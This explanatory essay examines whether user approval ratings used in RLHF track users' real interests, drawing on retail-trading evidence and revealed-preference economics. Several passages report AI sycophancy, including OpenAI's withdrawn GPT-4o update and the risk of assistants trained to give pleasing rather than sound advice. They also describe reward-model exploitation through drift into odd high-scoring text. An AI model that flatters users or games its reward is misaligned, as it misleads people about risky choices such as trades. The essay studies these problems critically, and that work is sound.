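# Is in-the-moment user approval a trustworthy training signal for AI assistants?

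## How user approval becomes a training signal

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. The developer first trains the model on a very large amount of text, which makes it fluent and well informed but not reliably helpful. Further training shapes how it answers, and much of that training has used people's reactions to its replies, such as a choice between two answers, a thumbs-up or a heart. These reactions are called in-the-moment approval here because people give them when they get the reply, before anyone knows what will follow from it. Developers use them because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Whether the signal is trustworthy depends on how well it tracks the user's interests, meaning whatever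 is in fact good for the user.

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a trained model so that it produces replies people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the version that many later developers adapted. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked answers that the model had produced. The contractors preferred a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The team described its model as fitted to the stated preferences of one group, mostly its contractors and researchers, and did not equate these with human values in general.

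### From one question to a changed model

Suppose a user tells an assistant she wants to spend $2,000 on call options on a chip maker that reports its earnings the next day, and asks how to place the order. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. If the share is still below that price by then, the option expires worthless and she loses everything she paid. The assistant drafts two replies. Reply A lists the steps in her broker's app and adds a cheerful remark about her timing. Reply B lists the same steps, but opens with a warning that she could lose the whole $2,000 and asks what the money is for. She picks Reply A and is pleased with it.

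The developer now has a record of her question, the chosen reply and the rejected one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected such records at Anthropic from crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, who chose between two replies at each turn of a conversation. Workers could mark how strong their preference was, but the team threw out the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so a moderate preference for Reply A would look the same in the data as a strong one. Lambert also points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen reply need only be better than the alternative on the screen, so one reply would still have won if both had left out the risk.

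From many thousands of these records the developer fits a reward model, a second model that reads a question and a reply and returns a single number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) - r(A)))

If Reply A scores 2.0 and Reply B scores 0.9, the exponent is -1.1, exp(-1.1) is about 0.33, and the predicted chance that a rater picks Reply A is 1/1.33, or 75%. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here it is about 0.29 if the rater picked Reply A and about 1.39 if the rater picked Reply B. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over all the records.

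Only the difference between the two r scores affects the prediction, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 75%. A gap of 1.1 means the odds are three to one that someone like the raters would choose Reply A, since 1.1 is roughly the natural logarithm of 3. Reward models can estimate such odds well. When Bai and colleagues trained theirs on helpfulness comparisons alone, the predicted probabilities matched how often workers made each choice. But r doesn't measure whether the advice was correct, how much better one reply was, or what happened to the person who took it. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course built on the same textbook, lists the factors this one number combines, including honesty, tone, length, the rater's culture and the design of the interface.

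In the last step the assistant itself changes. The developer gives it a question, lets it write a reply, scores the reply with the reward model, and adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more probable. No human needs to read these replies. Most of the questions need not come from humans either: Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their existing data and 369,000 that a language model had generated. To keep the assistant near its starting point they subtracted a penalty:

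total reward = r - λ × D(trained model, starting model)

D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities for different replies have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only for replies like those it was fitted on, and an assistant that drifts far enough may produce odd text that scores well but helps nobody. The strength of the penalty depends on λ, which Bai and colleagues set to 0.001. D usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.1-point gap between two replies corresponds to about a 52.5% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

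One user's click has little effect on the assistant. But if raters generally favour replies like Reply A, the next person who asks about options will get a reply closer to Reply A, regardless of their savings.

Approval is seldom the only reward. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and that the relative weights shape the resulting model. The company had just withdrawn a GPT-4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, or more prone to telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Developers who train on approval therefore also have to decide how much weight to give it.

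### Who approves, when, and knowing what

The word "feedback" covers signals from different people at different moments.

| Signal | Who judges | When | Knowledge of the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | A contractor or crowdworker, usually with nothing riding on the answer | On reading two replies | None beyond what the rater can foresee or look up |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user | Usually soon after reading | Little beyond what the user can check on the spot |
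| Emoji reaction | The user | On reading, often as the conversation closes | As for thumbs |
| Continued use | Nobody directly; the developer infers approval from behaviour | Minutes to days later | Almost none within minutes; perhaps some after days, mixed with habit and mood |

Developers can select paid raters, who can follow written guidelines and take their time, but these raters are still weak judges of anything that needs checking. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing broken web links. The company's researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time on average, while chance would give 50%. A rater who read the options question would not have $2,000 at stake and would never learn how the trade turned out.

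Users know things that raters do not, such as what they meant, what they have already tried, and whether the button the assistant described exists in their app. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their replies with and without access to users' feedback. Revisions made with the feedback fixed the targeted problem significantly more often, and language model judges often missed the improvement. This is good evidence that users can spot a defect in front of them, but it does not cover defects that show up a week later.

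Quick reactions carry less information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant at Meta trained partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. The hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. A user who put a heart on Reply A would more likely be thanking the assistant than judging what it said about options trading.

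Continued use is the hardest signal to interpret. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe building social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and recording whether a user carried on within ten minutes of a reply. This measure suits a product whose stated goal is engagement, but the team still found behavioural data so noisy that it made trained annotators' preferences the main reward. For the options question, the measure could favour a confusing answer over a satisfying one, because a satisfied user leaves to place her order while a confused one stays to ask again.

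Han and colleagues checked their signals against whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after starting. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, and the same rise in thumbs-up with 5% higher odds. But returning is itself a sign of liking the product, and people may return to an assistant that serves them badly, particularly if they have no way of finding out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a 2026 study, notes that users may find out late whether financial, dietary or career advice was correct, which makes it hard for them to learn from the outcome.

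### Three standards for the same reply

Judging whether a user was right to approve of a reply requires a standard other than approval. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interest or well-being, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as an individual or society defines it. Instructions and intentions do little to separate the two replies about options, since both replies explain how to place the order. Values include what is owed to other people, which matters less when someone risks only her own money. The argument over approval is mostly about revealed preferences, informed preferences, and interest or well-being.

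Revealed preference is the ranking of options inferred from what a person chooses. It is appealing in practice because choices produce data and nobody has to second-guess the chooser. Gabriel objects that many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, and that people choose things that harm them because of ignorance, addiction or a strong preference for the present. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align a system robustly.

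Reflective endorsement is what a person approves of after informed and calm consideration. The nearest item on Gabriel's list is informed preference, which is what someone would want if rational and informed. Gabriel uses the phrase "reflective endorsement" differently, for moral principles that people with differing beliefs could accept. The standard excludes approval based on slips or missing facts, but somebody must decide what counts as informed and calm. Gabriel adds, following Hume, that a fully informed person may still want something self-destructive.

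Welfare is how well a person's life goes for them, whether or not they approve of it at the time. Gabriel's version covers goods such as health, security, autonomy and social relationships, and he thinks people disagree less about these than about most moral questions. But nobody can observe welfare directly. Some philosophers also hold that it is only a matter of getting what one desires, which would make it more like the other two standards.

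The three standards can rank the replies differently, depending on the user's circumstances. She chose Reply A and placed the $2,000 trade, so Reply A is better by revealed preference. If the money was next month's rent, and a day later, having seen how easily such options expire worthless, she wishes the assistant had asked about it, then Reply B is better by reflective endorsement and very probably by welfare. If she instead studies the odds, sleeps on it, and still wants the thrill more than the rent, Reply A is better by reflective endorsement, but Reply B is still better by welfare. If the money was spare cash she had set aside for fun, Reply A may be better by all three. Whether the shares rise the next day doesn't affect these judgments, because a lucky outcome doesn't change how reckless the bet was when she asked.

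### The question in testable form

Training on approval assumes that what users approve of seldom differs much from what is good for them. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, criticise current training methods for assuming that a reply people like now will also benefit them later. One can test this assumption by collecting pairs of replies that users or raters have compared, and measuring how often the preferred reply is also the one that better serves the user's interests. Agreement near 100% would make approval an excellent signal, 50% would make it no better than chance, and anything lower would mean that training on approval tends to work against users' interests. An average can mislead, since agreement on ninety-five comparisons about recipes may hide disagreement on five about risky trades. The measurement also needs a standard for users' interests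 that doesn't depend on which reply was chosen, because if the choice defines what is best for the user, agreement is 100% by definition.

There are few records of how an assistant's advice worked out for users, because hardly anyone checks afterwards. Better records exist for retail trading, in which private individuals buy and sell investments with their own money. The trades are voluntary, brokers record each one, and researchers can compare how much money a person ended up with to what they would have had by doing nothing.

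Trading is only an analogy for rating replies. Traders stake their own savings and eventually see the result, which gives them more reason to choose carefully than raters have. If even traders' choices go against their interests, we shouldn't presume that low-effort ratings are accurate. However, judging whether an explanation is clear is far easier than predicting a share price, and money is only one part of welfare, so a failure rate measured among traders can't simply be applied to thumbs-ups.

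## Checking choices against outcomes in retail trading

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, compared trading with doing nothing for 66,465 American households that held shares through one large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. A discount broker carries out orders without giving advice, so the households chose their own shares and when to trade them. The median household had $16,210 in shares, usually of two or three companies.

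Over those years the American stock market returned 17.9% a year. The average household earned 16.4% after trading costs, the fifth of households that traded most earned 11.4%, and the fifth that traded least earned 18.5%. Over six years, $10,000 grows to about $26,900 at the market's rate, $24,900 at the average household's, $19,100 at the most active group's and $27,700 at the least active group's.

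### What the active households paid for

The active households did not pick noticeably worse stocks. Barber and Odean sorted the households into five equal groups by turnover, the fraction of a portfolio that its owner replaces in a month, and calculated what each group earned before and after costs.

| Group | Monthly turnover | Monthly return before costs | Monthly return after costs | After-cost return minus that of the untouched portfolio |
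|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least active fifth | 0.19% | 1.48% | 1.47% | -0.02 points |
| Second | 1.24% | 1.47% | 1.41% | -0.08 points |
| Third | 2.89% | 1.49% | 1.36% | -0.17 points |
| Fourth | 5.98% | 1.51% | 1.27% | -0.30 points |
| Most active fifth | 21.49% | 1.55% | 1.01% | -0.59 points |

Before trading costs, the five groups earned almost the same returns. Buying a holding and later selling it cost about 4% of its value on average. Commissions made up three percentage points of that, and the remaining point was the bid-ask spread, the difference between a share's buying price and its lower selling price at the same moment. A household in the most active group replaced its portfolio about two and a half times a year and paid these costs each time.

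The last column compares each group's return with what it would have earned by keeping the shares it held at the start of the year. Trading lowered the average household's return by about two percentage points a year and the most active group's by about seven. Costs explain roughly three-quarters of the average household's shortfall and more than four-fifths of the most active group's. The rest arose because the shares they bought did slightly worse than the ones they sold. The most active group also favoured small, volatile companies. After adjusting for this, Barber and Odean found that the group's returns before costs were about 0.36 points a month lower than such shares should have earned. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance, and even if it is right, costs make up more than half of the total shortfall.

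Barber and Odean also used returns before costs to test whether the trading was rational. Someone who trades on useful information should earn enough extra before costs to cover them. The active households didn't. Lower risk didn't make up for this either, since their return per unit of risk was about half that of the least active group. Barber and Odean concluded that overconfidence explained the pattern better, because people who overrate what they know will trade on it without earning enough to cover the costs. They accepted that people sometimes trade to raise cash, rebalance or save tax, but doubted that these motives could explain turnover above 250% a year.

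Results varied widely around these averages. After costs, 43.4% of households still beat the market, and a quarter beat it by more than six percentage points a year, so one household's good run is weak evidence that it traded wisely. Many of the losses were also small in dollar terms, since two percent of the median portfolio is about $320 a year. Since many American brokers no longer charge commission, the 1990s figures overstate what it costs to trade shares today.

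### Day traders in Brazil and options traders in India

Most people who trade derivatives would have lost money even with lower commissions. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. They include the call options in the earlier example and futures, which commit two parties to trade at a set price on a later date. Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2020), in *Day trading for a living?*, followed everyone who began day trading Brazilian equity futures between 2013 and 2015. Day traders open and close their positions within a single day.

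Of the traders who continued for at least 300 days, 97% lost money, and only 0.4% earned more than a bank teller's $54 a day. The best trader averaged $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, a trader whose true average was zero would do at least that well about one time in fifty, so even the top result could be luck. Chague and colleagues found no evidence that these traders learned from experience, even though people who last 300 days might be expected to be the talented ones, since the others can leave.

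India has far more of these traders. In August 2026 its market regulator, SEBI (2026), released two studies of individuals who trade equity derivatives, nearly all of whom trade options. Patankar and Rath (2026), in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, used client records from 15 brokers that serve about 90% of these traders, 7.86 million people in the year to March 2026. After costs, 87.7% of them lost money, and the average across all traders was a loss of about ₹117,000. About three-quarters of the traders whose income SEBI knew had declared less than ₹500,000 a year.

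Costs mattered less here than in the American data, since 82.1% of traders had lost money even before paying them. Apart from costs, one party's gain on a derivative is another's loss, and many of the winners were professionals. Individuals as a group lost about ₹720 billion before costs, while firms trading on their own account made about ₹440 billion and foreign investors about ₹140 billion. Individuals lost heavily on options even in a quarter when India's main share index rose by about 9%, so a falling market doesn't explain the losses either. As in the American data, heavier trading went with worse results. Over two years, about 86% of fairly light options traders lost money, compared with about 95% of the heaviest. Patankar and Rath also list studies from other countries, where between two-thirds and nine-tenths of retail traders in comparable products typically lost money.

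On the test proposed earlier, where 50% is chance, choosing to trade Indian derivatives rather than hold cash left people with more money about 12% of the time. That figure covers only people who decided to trade. Most Indians don't, and they lose nothing by staying out, so the figure doesn't show that people generally choose badly. But for this product, someone's decision to trade is very poor evidence that trading made them money.

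The 87.7% also counts every loser equally, whether the loss was small or ruinous. Among those who lost, about 41% lost ₹10,000 or less over the year. Another 23% lost more than ₹100,000 each, and this group accounted for 90% of all the money lost.

### Why losing doesn't stop people

SEBI's second study, on trading behaviour, gives little sign that people stop or improve after losing money, either of which would bring their choices closer to their financial interests over time. Around 90% of people who had lost money two years running and kept trading lost again the next year, according to the press release reproduced in TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026). Outlook Money's *The Longer You Trade F&O, The More Likely You Are To Lose* lists the rates for the years to March 2024, 2025 and 2026 as 91.6%, 92.0% and 90.0%.

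Among all individual traders, 91.1%, 90.9% and 87.7% lost money in the same three years, so people who had already lost twice did only slightly worse than traders overall. Experience didn't help, since 87.8% of newcomers lost money in the latest year, compared with 87.7% of people who had traded before.

The Outlook Money headline goes further and claims that traders do worse over time, because 91% of first-year traders lost money, compared with 96.5% of those with four years' experience. But TradingQnA's *Win Rate, Capital, Experience*, a summary on an Indian trading forum, describes the figure for five-year traders as a cumulative loss. If the other figures are also cumulative, they would rise with experience even if nobody's trading got worse, because when people lose money on average, fewer of them are still ahead the longer they trade.

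A few people win consistently. Among those who traded in all five years to March 2026, 65.6% lost every year and 0.5% made a profit every year. If each trader had faced the overall odds every year, regardless of earlier results, about 60% would have lost all five times, close to the actual share, but fewer than one in 100,000 would have won all five times. So some traders probably have skill or a better strategy.

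Whether people keep trading doesn't show whether they have made or lost money. About 88% of people who had made more than ₹1 million over the three years to March 2024 traded again in the next two years, as did about 88% of those who had lost more than ₹1 million. But the big winners had a 48% chance of another profit, while the big losers had a 4.7% chance of making one. Among people whose gain or loss was under ₹100,000, only 53% to 55% traded again.

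In *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), Rachana Baid, dean of the SEBI-founded securities institute NISM, argues that traders with big losses keep trading because they want to break even and quitting would make the loss permanent. This is plausible, but people who trade heavily are also more likely to have large gains or losses and to trade again, however they feel about their losses. SEBI treats the pattern as an association and does not attribute a motive to the traders.

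People's reluctance to accept a loss is easier to see in single trades. The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell winning investments early and hold losing ones too long. Odean measured it in a 1998 study of 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker, using records from 1987 to 1993. Each time an investor sold shares, Odean sorted the shares in the account into those trading above their purchase price and those below it. Investors sold 14.8% of the shares that were up and 9.8% of those that were down, so they were about one and a half times as likely to sell a share that was up.

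This habit is costly. In the United States, investors who sell losers can use the realised loss to reduce the tax they owe. The winners that Odean's investors sold also beat the losers they kept by about 3.4 percentage points over the following year. A common explanation for the habit is that investors enjoy being right when they sell a winner and put off admitting they were wrong by keeping a loser.

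The disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners and keep losers, can also make investors look better than they are, because their completed trades will contain too many winners. Barber and Odean discuss an earlier study of 2,500 brokerage accounts in which investors' stock picking was judged quite respectable on the basis of completed trades. SEBI also leaves out positions still open at the end of the year, but it probably misses few losses this way, because 97% of index-options turnover is in contracts with a week or less to run. An assistant's developer who hears only from users who come back to report a result could have a more serious version of this problem.

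In another Brazilian study, Chague, Giovannetti, Guimaraes and Maciel (2023) examined 39,744 people who had day traded on at least 30 days between 2012 and 2018 and then quit. According to LeCompte's summary in *What Makes Day Traders Give Up?*, the decision to quit was related to whether the trader's last day had ended in a gain or a loss and to the trader's win rate (the share of days that ended in profit). It was not related to how much the trader had lost or to overall profitability.

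Suppose a trader makes $50 a day for eight days and loses $300 a day for two. He has made money on 80% of days but is down $200 overall. If he keeps trading because he usually wins and yesterday went well, he is acting on how trading has recently felt and ignoring his overall loss. Everyone in the sample eventually quit, so the study is better evidence about when people quit than about who quits. It also left out trading costs, and the relationships it found may not be causal.

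The same caution applies to SEBI's data on people who quit trading, which are only weak evidence that losses drive people out. Between 86% and 89% of those who quit had lost money in their last quarter, but about 85% of all quarters ended in a loss, including those of people who stayed.

A high win rate can also go with very large losses. SEBI compared strategies in a random sample of 5,050 traders, and TradingQnA reports that about 90% of those who only bought options lost money, against about 44% of those who mostly sold them. A seller collects a payment from the buyer and keeps it if the option expires worthless, but may owe far more if it doesn't. The sellers who lost money lost about ₹5.2 million each on average, roughly forty times as much as the losing buyers. The seller figures come from only about 100 people, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a win rate doesn't show the size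 of losses at all. Neither does a count of thumbs-ups, because a ruinous piece of advice adds at most one thumbs-down, and only if the user blames the advice and returns to the conversation to say so.

In a later review, *The Behavior of Individual Investors*, Barber and Odean (2013) describe a related habit as naive reinforcement learning, in which investors repeat what coincided with pleasure and avoid what coincided with pain. If users' approval depends on how a reply feels at the time, RLHF will likewise teach the assistant to write replies that feel good, whether or not the advice turns out well.

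### When the app changes the choice

The design of a trading app can change traders' choices, and experiments can separate its influence from what traders already wanted. Ontario's securities regulator (OSC, 2022) ran a randomised trial of two common features: points for making trades, and a list of the most traded shares. It gave 2,430 people $10,000 each in play money to invest in a simulated market. Those who earned points for buying and selling made 39% more trades than the control group.

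The points had negligible value, according to GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, the regulator's investor education site, and they gave participants no information about which shares to buy. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the members of each group would on average have wanted the same things from investing. An observer who inferred preferences from behaviour would still have concluded that the people with points valued trading more. The points did not make an extra trade more likely to be profitable, and in a real market each extra trade would have cost money.

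The most-traded list had a smaller effect, making people who saw it 14% more likely to trade the shares on it. This result is harder to interpret because someone might reasonably take a share's popularity as a hint. The points are the cleaner test, but people may trade more freely with play money than with their own, so the 39% shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the effect of points in a real account.

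What people choose also depends on what is on offer. By the year to March 2024, Indian exchanges had weekly options expiring on almost every trading day. From November 2024, SEBI allowed each exchange to offer weekly contracts on only one share index. Options on their expiry day fell from 70% of index-options turnover in the year to March 2025 to 59% the following year. Traders moved to longer contracts only briefly. Weekly contracts dropped from 98% of turnover to about 82% after the change, then recovered to about 97% as traders switched to the remaining weekly contracts. SEBI also raised the minimum contract size, and the government increased a tax on trades, so these figures can't isolate the effect of any one measure. They suggest that traders strongly preferred short bets, but that how often they bet on expiry day depended partly on how many expiry days the exchanges offered.

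App designers can test for this kind of influence. *Gamification Revisited*, a report by the regulator OSC on a follow-up experiment, encourages trading platforms to run A/B tests, in which random groups of users see different versions of a product, and to examine users' outcomes as well as their behaviour. A platform that measured only the number of trades would count the points as a success. An assistant's developer could make the same mistake with a friendlier tone or a well-placed request for feedback, either of which might bring in more thumbs-ups without improving the advice.

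The trading data show that people can freely and repeatedly choose something that leaves most of them poorer, and that experience does not always lead them to stop. This does not prove that all of them were acting against their interests. Brokers' records contain prices, costs and balances, but not what a person hoped to get from trading or whether she enjoyed it. A household that gave up $320 a year may have found the entertainment worth the money, while someone who traded options to pay off a debt and lost his savings clearly did not get what he wanted. To tell such cases apart, one would need to know what each trader had planned before the gains and losses began.

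## Deciding whether a costly choice is a taste or a mistake

Someone who loses money by trading may enjoy it enough to accept the loss, just as others spend money on concert tickets. Economists have traditionally inferred people's preferences from their choices. By their reasoning, a trader who could have kept her money must have preferred to trade. If that reasoning is sound, it also applies to the user who picks the cheerful Reply A over the reply with the warning, and approval would be a very good guide to users' interests.

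In 1938, Paul Samuelson wanted economists to stop guessing how much satisfaction people get from goods and to work from what they buy. If a person buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Her choices yield a ranking only if they don't contradict each other. Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who chooses bundle A when she could have had B never chooses B when she could have had A.

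Suppose a woman has $60 a month to spend on cinema tickets and small bets, which cost $10 each. In January she buys four tickets and two bets, although she could have bought two tickets and four bets for the same money. In February tickets cost $8 and bets cost $11, and she spends her $60 on two tickets and four bets. Her January bundle would have cost only $54, so no fixed ranking explains both choices. If tickets had instead risen to $12 and bets had fallen to $9, the January bundle would have cost $66. She could not have afforded it, so the same switch would have been consistent with a fixed ranking.

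With more goods, one also has to rule out longer circles, in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives the general form of such results: behaviour obeys certain rules if and only if some well-defined objective can account for it. Andrews proposes giving language models made-up choice problems and penalising inconsistent answers. This requires no human feedback because the test only checks whether the answers are consistent with each other. For the same reason, passing is no sign of good judgment, since a trader who always bought whichever option was closest to expiring would pass.

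### From a ranking to a claim about interests

A ranking that fits a person's choices is descriptive, and is mainly useful for predicting what she will choose next. The normative claim that the ranking shows what is good for her needs a separate argument. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) gives the example of someone who chooses blueberries over huckleberries. We can predict that she will do so again in similar circumstances. But to conclude that anyone choosing for her should pick blueberries, we must also assume that making the choice herself doesn't affect which berries she prefers.

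This assumption is harmless for berries but not for everything. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin discuss a person who always shares with others when she can. She may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid feeling guilty and would be happier if nobody had asked. Her choices look the same in both cases. Likewise, someone who trades whenever she has a trading app on her phone might be happier without the app, but we couldn't tell that from her trades.

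There are still good reasons to start from people's choices. The woman buying $2,000 of call options knows things that her broker and her AI assistant mostly don't: whether the money is next month's rent, how much she enjoys following a company's results, and how she would feel about missing a rise. People who overrule others also tend to have their own interests. A broker who could dismiss withdrawals as mistakes would call many of them mistakes, and a developer free to discount any rating it thought unwise could train its assistant to do whatever made money. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, adds that the alternatives have serious difficulties too, since they require economists either to measure well-being directly or to make assumptions about people's underlying aims that may be impossible to verify.

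These reasons are weaker when the chooser lacks relevant knowledge. A trader knows more than a regulator about her own finances, but less about how often such trades lose money. Choices are also reliable evidence only about situations people actually face, as Gabriel notes, so a user who has never seen a reply that asks about her savings hasn't shown whether she would want one.

### What the traders might be buying

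The simplest defence of losing traders is that they enjoy trading enough to accept the cost, as people do with other hobbies. Some may instead want a small chance of a large win. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, let 148 people keep a sum of money or stake it on one of two gambles. One gamble mostly produced small losses but occasionally a large gain, and the other mostly produced small gains but occasionally a large loss. About 76% of people chose to gamble, and 77% of those took the gamble with the rare large gain. Buying options has roughly the same payoffs as that gamble, so someone who likes long shots may accept a 90% chance of losing. A taste for long shots can't explain why people sell options, since sellers get frequent small gains and rare large losses.

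Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2019), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, defend the American households in Barber and Odean's study without relying on either taste. They built a mathematical model of a household with a fluctuating income, some shares and some bonds. The household pays a fee to move money into or out of shares, and each month it decides whether a move is worth the fee. Its beliefs about its income and about share returns are accurate. After a bad month, it may pay the fee and sell shares to avoid cutting its spending.

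The team simulated 4,000 such households, adjusting their patience and their dislike of risk to match the real results as closely as possible. In the simulation, the most active fifth replaced 18.4% of their shares each month and earned 0.40 percentage points a month less after costs than the least active fifth. The real figures were 21.5% and 0.46 points. Most of the simulated gap came from a fixed fee of about $56 to buy and $61 to sell, which is a larger share of a small holding. Giving the households mistaken beliefs, such as faith in worthless signals about returns, did not improve the model's fit to the trading data.

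So heavy trading and poor returns can, in principle, come from people who know what they are doing. But the model's households are extremely impatient, valuing a benefit a year away at only 80% of the same benefit now. Bonaparte and colleagues acknowledge that raising this to 96% would substantially reduce both the trading and the gap in returns. The simulated households also have financial wealth of only about a quarter of a year's income, compared with 2.4 years' income in American survey data. Bonaparte and colleagues infer that Barber and Odean's households were unusual, but the model could equally be wrong about why they traded.

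The model also contains only one kind of share, so its households can move money between shares and bonds but can't sell one company's shares to buy another's. Real households made such trades, and the shares they bought did slightly worse than the ones they sold. Because the model rules out this mistake, it is poor evidence that real households didn't make it.

Bonaparte and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which households benefit from the act of trading. This is the closest they came to testing the defence that people trade for entertainment. The benefit that best fitted the trading data was about 0.06% of a month's income. When they also fitted the model to households' wealth and the share of it held in stocks, the best-fitting benefit rose to 34% of a month's income for every month in which a household traded. They describe this version as hard to interpret because it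 gives the household extra money to spend as well as pleasure.

An earlier paper in the same project, *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns* (Bonaparte and Cooper, 2010), reached a different conclusion. It reported that neither its rational households nor its overconfident ones reproduced Barber and Odean's findings. Its model had a single asset and yearly decisions. The rational households traded more after good returns, so those who traded earned 6.0% before costs and those who didn't earned 4.9%, whereas real households earned about the same before costs however much they traded. The fees were also too small to produce the real gap in returns. A fee of about $60 could have done so only if the average trade had been about $1,000, but it was about $12,500.

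The later model fits better, but the reversal shows how much the answer depends on details such as how many assets a household can hold and how often it decides. Even a good fit would not show whether the choice is a taste or a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that an inventive enough economist can build a rational model of any behaviour by choosing suitable assumptions about what people care about. Telling the two apart requires evidence that would be different if the choice were a taste than if it were a mistake.

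### Looking for mistakes in people's choices

If a costly choice reflects a taste, the trader should still make it under some conditions that would correct a mistake. Would she choose the same thing if she knew the true odds, if the app presented the same options differently, or if she had to decide in advance? Would she accept, or even pay for, something that stopped her from changing her mind?

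Kőszegi and Rabin propose a way to find mistaken beliefs about odds from behaviour alone. The researcher starts from a preference that hardly anyone doubts, such as wanting more money rather than less, and infers a person's beliefs from their bets. If those beliefs differ from the true probabilities, the researcher looks for a theory of the error that also explains the person's behaviour elsewhere, and uses it to reinterpret their other choices.

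Their main example is a fair coin that has just come up heads three times. A woman chooses between a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails and one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. The first is worth $102.50 on average and the second $105, but she takes the first. After three tails, she likewise accepts a lower average payoff to bet on heads, and when she has seen no flips, she takes the bet with the higher average. The natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads. A taste for betting against streaks could also explain her choices, but it would be a strange taste and would explain little else.

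Recognising the mistake also helps to identify what she likes. Suppose that after three heads she prefers a gamble that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which she wrongly thinks is more likely, so she must like oranges better, even though her choice doesn't serve that preference well.

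One could similarly ask the woman with the call options whether she would rather have $50 if the options end in profit or a 40% chance of $50 regardless. If she chooses the first, she thinks the options have a better than 40% chance of ending in profit. If options like these have paid off only a quarter of the time, and she is just as optimistic about her other bets, she is probably mistaken about the odds. If she puts the chance at a quarter and buys them anyway, she more likely has a taste for long shots. A single bet would prove little, because a share price on a particular day has no agreed probability, unlike a coin flip.

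A more direct method is to show people the conflict and ask what they want to do about it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with money at stake. One rule might be that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants then chose between lotteries, and those whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could reconsider. Many changed their choices to fit the rule, so for these people, at least, the original choice was a mistake by their own standards.

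Deciding in advance is not always wiser. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts said what they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered much less than those who were craving one, although the future situation was the same for both groups. The calm participants had been through cravings many times and still underestimated them. A refusal to commit in advance is also ambiguous, because someone may wrongly expect to resist temptation, or may know that she won't and still dislike restricting her own choices.

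### What to do when choices conflict

If the same person chooses differently at different times, revealed preference needs a rule for which choices to follow. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer one that never overrules the chooser. They hold that a choice deserves respect simply because the person made it, not because it is evidence of a hidden true preference. One option is better for her than another, or "unambiguously chosen" over it, if she never chooses the other when the first is available.

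A trader with a losing position can sell it, hold it or double it. In the morning she would sell, but by the afternoon, after a further fall, she would hold. At neither time would she double it if she could sell or hold instead. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, selling and holding are both better for her than doubling, but neither is better than the other. They accept such gaps. They show that the rule never ranks options in a circle, and that any rule that settled more cases would sometimes have to go against what a person chose.

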